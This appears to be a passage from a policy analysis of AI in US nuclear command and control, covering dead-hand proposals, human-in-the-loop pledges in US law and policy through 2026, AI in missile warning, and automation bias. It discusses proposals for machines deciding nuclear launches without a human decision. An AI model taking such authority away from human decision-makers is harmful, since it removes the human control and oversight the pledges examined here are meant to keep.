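In August 2019 two US deterrence specialists argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need its own automated system because new Russian and Chinese weapons cut the time for a decision (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them.

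They considered three other options. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals to give them just as little time, in the hope that they would negotiate. The fourth option was a system in which the president chooses responses ahead of time and AI detects the attack, selects a response and directs the forces.

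The proposed system would go further than Perimeter. The Soviet system waited for nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, whereas the proposed one would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, possibly while the president was alive and able to decide. Lowther and McGiffin admitted some of the difficulties, such as that a program can master Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can train one on repeated nuclear wars. They also wrote that choosing this option over the others was not their main concern. Field (2019) left out most of this hedging in *Strangelove redux*, telling readers of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Lowther and McGiffin wanted to give AI "control over the launch button".

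The following month, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction replied in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), arguing first that the new weapons had not changed the strategic balance. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives the president more time. Its nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been for decades.

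O'Brien's second argument was that a launch system's data would be unreliable. Before a war, an enemy has every reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it will attack the sensors and the networks that connect them. Go players can see every piece on the board, but a launch system would have to decide whether a radar had gone silent because of a nuclear attack, a conventional attack or a broken cable. If its designers made it tolerant enough to ignore such losses, he saw no reason to think it would do better than the people it replaced.

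The argument about data is the stronger of the two. The threat from cruise missiles is old but may still be unsolved, and Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president has been in danger all along. Missile submarines at sea protect the weapons, but their crews still need an order to fire. O'Brien's other suggestions address this problem more directly. He proposed mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air and keep the president safe for longer. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions like those British prime ministers write for their submarine commanders. All of these keep the decision with a human and would work even if Russia automated its own forces.

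The Soviet planners, like Lowther and McGiffin, wanted automation because the other side's missiles might kill their leaders, not because the other side had automated. A pledge doesn't remove those missiles, so it leaves this motive in place. Both games above omit the motive because they assume a state cares only whether its rival automates. The commission also omitted it when it expected mutual confidence about launch systems to remove the incentive to build them.

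### Threats backed by a machine

Automation might also appeal to a government that wants to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up control in a similar way.

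They tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. The first version of the warning did not mention nuclear weapons, but in the next, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored it. This nuclear threat took two forms: either humans would decide whether to launch, or AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. In the two public surveys, each person saw only one of the nuclear threats, while the members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

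After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and stated whether they would support crossing it. Explicit nuclear threats worked better than the vague warning in all three experiments. In the first, the share who thought nuclear use likely rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 percent. The added effect of automation was less consistent:

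| Sample | Estimated chance of nuclear use, automated against human-controlled threat | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 points higher | Lower: 20 percent strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 percent |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 percent) | About 9 points less support for defying it |

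In the first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz told people explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later surveys to make the test harder, which may be why the effect on the public's willingness to defy Russia weakened. People in the first survey also became more afraid of an accident, by over 13 points, but the MPs saw no significant difference in that risk.

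Oddly, the MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they did not find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. In a later article for War on the Rocks, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), they introduced the study by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the second claim holds for the MPs, who are closest to the decision.

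The design also favored automation by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the launch system was switched on. A real government would have to persuade its enemy of this, and the enemy might suspect a bluff. Yarynich made a related point when he called the secrecy of Perimeter "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters only an adversary who knows about it.

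Even so, the experiments weaken the commission's argument. In the assurance game, a state that automates alone gets 3, less than the 4 it gets when both refrain. If automation also let it seize territory while its opponents backed down, that 3 might become a 5. Automating would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would become the prisoner's dilemma that the commission named. The commission's recommendation works best for governments that want only to be safe and worst for one that plans to use nuclear threats to gain something.

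### Promises that nobody can check

Critics can fault the commission for inconsistency about reputation as well as for its double standard over verification. The commission expected Russian and Chinese promises on a weapons ban to be empty, and thought a ban would put no political pressure on the states most likely to misuse the weapons. Yet it proposed to shame the same two governments if they refused the nuclear pledge. It did not explain why they would care about their reputation in one case but not the other.

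The assurance game offers a better defense of the pledge than any the commission gave. An army that secretly breaks a ban on autonomous weapons may win battles with them, so it always has a reason to cheat. A government that secretly automates its nuclear launch mainly endangers itself, unless it needs the system for one of the reasons above. It might keep its promise without inspectors because it never wanted the system. The commission undercut this defense when it called the nuclear case a prisoner's dilemma, since in that game a promise without enforcement is as empty as the commission said the other promises would be.

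The defense is limited because a state would make the pledge whether or not it meant to keep it. Under the same payoffs, a state that intends to refrain gets 4 if its rival also refrains and 1 if the rival doesn't, so it wants the rival to trust its pledge. But a state that secretly intends to automate also does better if its rival refrains, getting 3 instead of 2. An outsider who hears the pledge therefore learns little about whether the state will keep it. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said on ChinaTalk that making such statements real would require understanding how each country is building AI into its military, "which is obviously a well-kept secret".

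A government's refusal to make the pledge might reveal more than a promise would. Chinese participants in unofficial talks with American experts had hesitated to say that their government would make the commitment, and the commission treated this as a reason for concern. But a government might also refuse because it dislikes discussing its nuclear forces or doesn't want to endorse an American initiative. A pressure campaign would treat any refusal as proof of irresponsibility and could make agreement harder for a government that had no plans to automate anything.

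## How the pledge entered US policy and law

Between 2022 and 2024 the pledge entered a Pentagon policy review, a presidential directive and an act of Congress. President Trump rescinded the directive in June 2026, and in November 2026 Congress was still negotiating a defense bill that might ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. None of these texts adopts the commission's rule word for word, and the differences affect how much of a launch humans must control.

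### The sentence in the Nuclear Posture Review

The Biden administration sent a classified Nuclear Posture Review to Congress in March 2022 and published an unclassified version on 27 October. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably caused the delay, according to *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists.

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022, p. 13) promises to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commission's rule covers only the decision to authorize nuclear use. The review assumes that the president makes that decision and requires people in the steps before and after it. "Informing" covers at least part of the work of the warning crews and the president's advisers, and "executing" covers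 sending the order and launching the missiles.

The commission's rule would allow a computer to replace the launch crews and fire the missiles whenever it received a valid presidential order, since a human would have authorized the launch, but the review would not allow this because nobody would act between the order and the launch. The review also leaves less room for a president to approve an automatic launch in advance, since no person would then take part in the warning or the launch.

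The review doesn't define "critical", so officials can decide which actions count. The sentence also allows a person to be in the loop but do very little, like an officer who has ten seconds to confirm the software's output. It doesn't mention AI, so it covers older kinds of automation too, but it addresses rivals' fears about AI less directly than the statement the commission wanted.

In the same paragraph, the Pentagon argued that US forces can absorb a first attack, so the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy", and that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation" by the president. If that is right, the pledge gives up almost nothing, because automation would save time that the president doesn't need. Lowther and McGiffin had started from the opposite premise in their proposal for an American dead hand. They could reply that their system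 was meant for an attack with almost no warning, even if such an attack is implausible.

Two former officials described on ChinaTalk how the sentence got into the review. Pranay Vaddi said that its drafters and the leaders who approved it wanted language on AI. Chris McGuire, who Vaddi said was more involved at the time, remembered less enthusiasm. He said that when he suggested the pledge in mid-2021, while working at the White House, Pentagon officials found it "weird" and wondered why anyone would use AI that way. He said it "slipped into the review" almost because they had more important things to argue about.

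McGuire began his account with the commission's final report, which had come out a few months before he made his suggestion. He presented the report as background to the sentence but did not say outright that he took the idea from it. The link can therefore be traced, but it depends on one participant's memory. He also said that the plan included getting a commitment from China, which the commission had also recommended. The sentence itself contains no request to other governments, although Britain and France made similar commitments the same year.

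### The bill of 2023

In spring 2023, three Democrats (Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer) and one Republican (Representative Ken Buck) tried to turn the policy into a legal ban. They introduced a bill in the House on 26 April and in the Senate on 1 May.

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), the bill before the U.S. Congress, would have prohibited spending federal money to use an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch. This standard required humans to control the selection and engagement of targets as well as "the time, location, and manner of use". The word "time" covers advance approval more clearly than either the commission or the Pentagon did, because a president who approves a launch but lets a machine choose when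 it happens does not control the time.

In other respects the bill was narrower than the 2022 sentence. It applied only to autonomous weapons systems. Software that assesses a missile warning or recommends an option to the president is not a weapon, so the bill left out most of what the review called "informing". The bill also restricted spending to *use* such a system. Its operative text did not mention developing, buying or testing one, so it would apparently have let the Pentagon build an automatic launch system as long as nobody put it into service.

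The bill has a clearer link to the commission than any other document. It opens with nine findings, one of which names the commission and quotes its recommendation, while another quotes the sentence from the Nuclear Posture Review. The bill never became law. The House referred its version to the committees on armed services and foreign affairs, according to LegiScan's *US SB1394* (2023), and the Senate sent its version to the Armed Services Committee. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

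### The 2024 memorandum and section 1638

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set policy for how the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI. A framework published with it listed the uses of AI prohibited to the agencies, including taking the human out of the loop for the actions covered by the 2022 sentence.

The government had now turned an international pledge into an order to its own agencies, and this time it mentioned AI explicitly. Neither the memorandum nor the framework is known to credit the commission, so they parallel its work with no known direct link. The commission may still have influenced them indirectly, because the framework's nuclear entry closely follows the wording of the 2022 review.

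Congress adopted its own version two months later in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The House passed the act by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, and Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*.

The nuclear provision is section 1638, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It begins with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force. Congress thought AI could strengthen strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient and help model how weapons work, but it wanted "particular care" taken not to expose the country's most critical strategic assets. Under the statement of policy that follows, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which include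 "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

Read strictly, this wording protects the steps after the president's decision. It assumes that the president decides, and it doesn't require human involvement in the warnings and advice behind that decision. Its added safeguard, which the commission's pledge lacks, is that AI should also not compromise "the validation of communications from command authorities". Crews do this validation before they launch, to confirm that an order is genuine.

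*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the advocacy group Encode, said the measure ensures that final authorization "remains firmly under human control". This overstates the provision, because the words "should not" are too weak to ensure anything. Encode also claimed to have helped develop key parts of section 1638 with the armed services committees. It has an interest in the claim, but if it is true, at least some of the provision came from a source other than the commission. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) compared the policy with the position that Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had recently taken. Section 1638 does not mention the commission, so this link is also a similarity rather than evidence of the commission's influence.

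### Who can undo each version

The same promise can be easy or hard to withdraw, depending on the kind of document that contains it.

| Kind of document | Example | Who can undo it | What happens if an official ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaratory policy | The 2022 sentence | The president, with a new statement | No legal penalty, but other governments may stop believing US promises |
| Executive directive | The 2024 memorandum and framework | The president, with a new directive | The president can discipline or dismiss the official |
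| Statement of policy in a statute | Section 1638 | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses | Congress can hold hearings or pass a stricter law |
| Prohibition in a statute | The 2023 bill, if it had passed | Congress, in the same way | The official breaks the law |

A president can set aside either executive document whenever he wants. A directive is still more useful than a declaration, because officials have to follow it until the president changes it. A Pentagon lawyer could have used the 2024 framework to stop a project, but a sentence in a strategy document provides weaker grounds for doing so.

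Section 1638 is a statement of policy in a statute, so it is hard to repeal, but it is fairly easy to ignore because it doesn't order anyone to do anything, withhold money or set a penalty. A president who wanted to automate part of the launch process could also say that the system did not "compromise" the principle of human action, and nobody would have a clear way to prove him wrong.

Even a prohibition would be hard to enforce during a nuclear crisis, since no court could act in the minutes before a launch. Its main effect would come years earlier, when lawyers and budget officials refused to approve a system that nobody could legally use. The 2023 bill's failure to address development and purchase was therefore a weakness. A president might also argue that his constitutional role as commander in chief bars Congress from telling him how to command nuclear forces.

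The difference between a policy and a prohibition has mattered more in practice since 9 January 2026, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A supplier that objected to its model having a role in nuclear launch decisions would have to show that the use was unlawful. Its argument would be weak under Section 1638, which only states a policy, but strong if the law prohibited the use.

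### What the executive branch says now

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". The framework of prohibited uses was published with NSM-25, so it was almost certainly rescinded too, along with its ban on taking humans out of the nuclear loop.

The repeal of the nuclear clause looks like a side effect, because neither of the administration's complaints about NSM-25 in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) concerned nuclear launch. The administration said that the memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and had made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

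The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. The most relevant provision requires the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a "succession of individuals" through which authority is exercised. An official could reasonably argue that a computer is not an individual and so cannot hold launch authority, but this reading gives much less protection than an explicit ban.

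Trump also ordered a classified annex, due by 3 September 2026. Outsiders cannot know whether it contains a nuclear clause. The Pentagon had the same deadline for rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons.

It is less clear whether the 2022 sentence is still US policy. The new memorandum does not withdraw it, because the sentence is in the Nuclear Posture Review, a separate and older document. But an administration can abandon a declaratory policy by not repeating it, and public sources do not settle whether Trump's Pentagon still considers itself bound by the sentence. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp called it a "prior American commitment" that still needed much work. They also judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. If so, the Pentagon may not have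 thought much about the sentence.

The most recent statement came from the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Frudd (2026), writing for The Epoch Times, reported Bessent's remarks to CNBC the next day. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) He added that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

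A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so Bessent's statement appears to cover nuclear launch and much more. But it is much vaguer than the 2022 sentence. A human can be "involved" by watching a screen, and the phrase "decisions that SI makes" implies that the machine may decide as long as a person takes some part. The commission had wanted a person to decide, at least for nuclear weapons. Bessent was also speaking in a television interview about a subject that belongs to other departments, and the White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for further comment before publication. His remarks show the administration's general attitude but are a poor guide to its nuclear policy.

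### The defense bills for 2026 and 2027

Section 1638 has no expiry date, so it remains law unless Congress repeals it. Whether the authorization act for fiscal year 2026 added anything on nuclear launch is less certain, but indirect evidence suggests it contained no ban. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* described the Senate Armed Services Committee as looking to regulate in this field "for the first time". Liang traced the idea of a nuclear ban to the unsuccessful 2023 bill and mentioned no law passed since. The 2026 act could still contain something weaker, such as another statement of policy or a request for a report.

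Efforts to pass a real prohibition resumed in June 2026. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced a bill on military AI on 8 June. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) had reported a few days earlier that the bill would prohibit AI from "making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon". On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which largely followed the Coons-Reed text. The Republican majority had accepted the language, so the proposal had support from both parties.

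The Senate draft would forbid the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is closer to the commission's rule than any earlier US text because it covers the decision itself, but it is narrower than the 2022 sentence because it appears not to cover the steps that inform or execute the decision. Liang called the ban categorical. Bloomberg Law's summary is more ambiguous and could mean that AI may not launch nuclear weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That qualification would make the ban much weaker, because the Pentagon has used the phrase for years without clearly defining it.

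The draft does not ban the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets. The 2023 bill had covered some of this, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban in a separate bill on 2 June. Without one, software could do much to shape the president's decision by drawing up the list of targets and attack options he chooses from.

The draft does not appear to credit the commission, so it only parallels the commission's work, although the 2023 version of the same proposal could be traced to the commission.

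The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the act on 5 June. That version tells the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and consider many of the same issues, but it gives fewer specific instructions. Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. They were still working on it in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. It is therefore unclear whether the nuclear ban will survive.

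### Senator Kelly's bills

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced two related bills in early June 2026. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) would set requirements for human judgment when the Pentagon's autonomous weapons use force. The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects its troops' skills, according to *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from Kelly's office.

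Neither bill had passed on its own by late November, but large parts of the first and a version of the skills study are in the Senate's draft defense act. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) credited Kelly with the human responsibility measure. Liang described the wider framework as mainly the work of Coons and Reed, with substantial portions from Kelly's bill. The nuclear ban seems to come from the Coons-Reed bill.

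The provisions on human responsibility in the Senate's text cover all autonomous weapons. Commanders would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how the weapons selected targets. The department's operational testing office would check that they work as expected against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might struggle to do this testing even if the text becomes law.

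Kelly's separate bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass them first. The provisions already in the defense act depend on negotiations between the House and the Senate.

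## AI in missile warning and advice to the president

No US version of the pledge bars AI from the rest of the nuclear command system, and the commission did not want one to. In an endnote to its first recommendation, NSCAI wrote that AI "should assist in some aspects" of nuclear command and control. It named early warning, early launch detection, and combining data from several sensors, which could confirm a detection by one sensor or show it to be false. The commission gave this exception one sentence, attached no conditions to it, and did not discuss how a president would know whether the software was right.

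### What the software would do

A warning satellite's infrared sensor picks up wildfires, gas flares and sunlight on clouds as well as rockets. To detect a launch, software has to find the heat source that brightens and moves like a missile. One way is to compare the source's infrared signature with those of known missiles, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. Existing warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results.

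Combining readings from different sensors is harder. A satellite detects a flash, and some minutes later a radar detects an object in flight. Software must determine whether both came from the same missile. A correct match gives officers good reason to believe the warning, but if the software matches a reflection with a piece of space debris, it can make two harmless events look like a confirmed attack. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. According to Agahi, AI could also search a sensor's readings for odd patterns that suggest the equipment is broken.

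Early warning is the broadest of the three tasks because it can include signs that appear before any launch, such as submarines leaving port or unusual orders to missile crews. It is closer to intelligence analysis than to physics. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans to merge satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi cautioned that AI may be good at spotting a launch but may lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat.

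The president sees only the warning officers' assessment, not the raw data. The officers base that assessment on the tracks on their screens, which software has produced by merging some signals and discarding others. Even with people in the loop at every stage, as promised in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, all of them could still rely on the same software for their information.

### The false alarm of September 1983

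Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from a base in the United States, and soon four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with Washington were very bad.

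Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he wasn't certain and later put the odds at about even. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. Colleagues watching the satellite's images could not see a launch. Ground radars had not detected anything either, though missiles that far away would not yet have been in their view. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made it look like rocket exhaust.

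Popular accounts often overstate Petrov's role by crediting him with preventing a nuclear war. If he had reported an attack, war would still have required his superiors to believe him and Soviet leaders to order a launch before radar data contradicted the satellite warning. The story also depends heavily on his own recollections, which became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Both supporters and critics of AI in warning systems can cite the incident. A program trained on years of data on sunlight and clouds might have rejected the reflections at once and left Petrov nothing to decide, which is the benefit the commission hoped for. But Petrov was right because he disbelieved a computer that rated its own warning as highly reliable. His main reason was that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, a belief that did not come from the satellite data. That reasoning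 would not always work, because a country that wanted only to kill the enemy's leaders might well begin with five.

### Why shared errors matter

Petrov had only one kind of sensor to rely on. A second kind is more useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how much more useful.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million, and a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. Over 10 billion days there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms. So the chance that any given alarm is real is 990 in 100,990, or about 1 percent. The chance is this low, even with a very good sensor, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

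Suppose there were a second sensor of the same quality, and its errors were independent of the first one's. About 980 of the 1,000 attacks would set off both sensors. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in the 10 billion days. If both sound an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore 980 in 981, or about 99.9 percent.

But suppose that whatever causes a false alarm in the first sensor also causes one in the second 1 percent of the time. The two would then agree on about 1,000 false alarms, slightly more than the 980 real detections, and the chance of an attack after two alarms would be about 49 percent. In general, if *a* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *s* the share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats, the chance of an attack after two alarms is very nearly *ad*² / (*ad*² + *fs*).

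| Alarms | Share of false alarms repeated | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | About 1 percent |
| Two | Only by coincidence | About 99.9 percent |
| Two | 1 percent | About 49 percent |
| Two | 10 percent | About 9 percent |
| Two | All | About 1 percent |

US warning crews check satellite data against radar data, and AI could weaken this safeguard even if the sensors stay the same. If one model interprets both sets of data, an event unlike anything in its training could cause it to misread both. Two models from different companies could also make the same mistake if both companies trained them on the same simulated attacks. The companies would have to use simulations and missile tests because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack.

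An AI filter can reduce false alarms without making simultaneous alarms from two sensors more trustworthy. If it removes nine-tenths of each sensor's false alarms, but the share common to both rises from 1 to 10 percent because they now use the same filter, the rate of shared false alarms, *fs*, stays the same. Two alarms then still mean about a 49 percent chance of attack. Crews would see far fewer single alarms but just as many false double alarms, and they might trust a double alarm more than before because the system had been quiet for so long. Using separate models and training data for each type of sensor would be safer, as would showing officers both results before software merges them.

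The calculation is also very sensitive to the starting estimate. In a crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be 1 in 10,000. One alarm from one sensor would then mean about a 91 percent chance of attack, even though the sensor has not improved. Most of the change comes from someone's opinion of the enemy's intentions. If an AI-written intelligence summary overstated the enemy's preparations, officers could believe a false alarm that they would have dismissed a month earlier.

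In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) was most concerned about this kind of indirect influence. He is a retired Air Force lieutenant general and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He argued that small errors in AI models could spread through connected systems and grow, even if the models were outside the nuclear command system. Conventional sensors, intelligence tools and planning software also shape what leaders believe, and leaders may not know that AI played any part. He thought that people underestimated the risk from language models, and that it was more immediate than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests.

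### Whether people check the machine

Keeping a person between the software and the launch order helps only if that person sometimes overrules the software. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, give reason to doubt that people will do so, although none of the best-known experiments tested nuclear warning crews.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, put 80 students through a simulated flight task. All had instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though they had learned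 that the instruments were reliable.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments that more closely resemble military decisions. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images of people, judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment about 58 percent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and about 67 percent of the time in the second, which had 423. Their accuracy fell substantially because the advice was random. However, participants could not check the images again, so some deference to a second opinion was reasonable when they were unsure of what they had seen.

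In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew most. So training could help, but a short introduction to the software might leave an officer more trusting than no introduction would.

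All three studies used members of the public or students, and no lives were at stake. Professional crews practice constantly and have procedures for questioning an alarm, but they have made the same mistake in war. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. Its software had classified the plane as a missile attacking the battery's radar, and the crew, who had very little time, accepted the classification.

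The problem may be even harder for warning crews. In the invented example, each sensor gives a false alarm about once in 274 years, so an officer could serve a whole career without seeing the software make a serious mistake. He would then have no experience of his own to help him judge when to doubt it. Petrov, by contrast, doubted his computer partly because he knew it was unreliable.

Shanahan (2026) also warned of "epistemic capture" in a speech in Washington on 11 September, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*. He thought it might be worse than automation bias, in which an officer accepts an AI output that he could have checked. Epistemic capture seems to mean that AI has shaped so much of what the officer believes that he has little independent knowledge left to check the output against. Shanahan thought the most serious AI risks to nuclear operations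 might come from epistemic capture and faster decisions, rather than from giving AI direct authority over the weapons.

### What Strategic Command has said

US Strategic Command operates the nuclear forces and would use many of these tools. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), the commander's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, lists nuclear command and control and missile threat assessment among the command's responsibilities. In a passage that Shanahan quoted, Cotton said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

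This is close to the commission's position. Both welcome AI as an aid and reserve authority for people, and both are equally vague about what the aid would involve. For example, a system that recommends a nuclear option in five seconds would accelerate decision-making and remain subordinate, because the president could reject the recommendation.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has talked more about how adversaries might use AI. In August 2026 he told an intelligence conference in Tampa that AI could help them improve their cyberattacks or speed up their targeting, which would shorten the time for decisions and make escalation more likely (Eurasia Review, *USSTRATCOM Commander*, 2026). He also warned of deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns, and said commanders had to "protect the integrity of the information that underpins our decisions". At the command's symposium in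 Omaha, he listed AI integration and the modernization of nuclear command and control among the Pentagon's current projects (Defense Daily, *STRATCOM*).

Neither commander's public remarks make clear which warning or command systems use AI now. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into these systems or its formal decision procedures. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), from the Washington nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, described AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative included intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as the command system itself.

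In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses were a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, except for work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. They noted that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* drew on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the same kind of AI was coming to the nuclear arsenal. It pointed to tools that predict when an enemy is about to launch and find targets whose loss would stop the enemy.

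Scharre and Depp may be right about the Pentagon's priorities, but The New Republic's concern could still be valid, because software bought for conventional intelligence can end up informing a nuclear decision without appearing in any nuclear budget. Scharre and Depp also made their judgment before the Defense Innovation Unit's plans became public. The limited evidence suggests that AI is being adopted slowly inside the command system and faster in the systems around it.

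### Fewer false alarms against too much trust

Supporters of AI in warning systems can point out that existing systems have failed repeatedly without it. Agahi noted that technical faults caused several past nuclear false alarms. A program that recognized a broken sensor would remove some of that danger. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, went further on ChinaTalk and said AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" because it would greatly improve warning and detection.

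They also expect AI to save time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists extra time for decision-makers as a possible stabilizing effect. If software cut the assessment of a warning from five minutes to two, a president with eight minutes to decide whether to start a nuclear war would have eleven.

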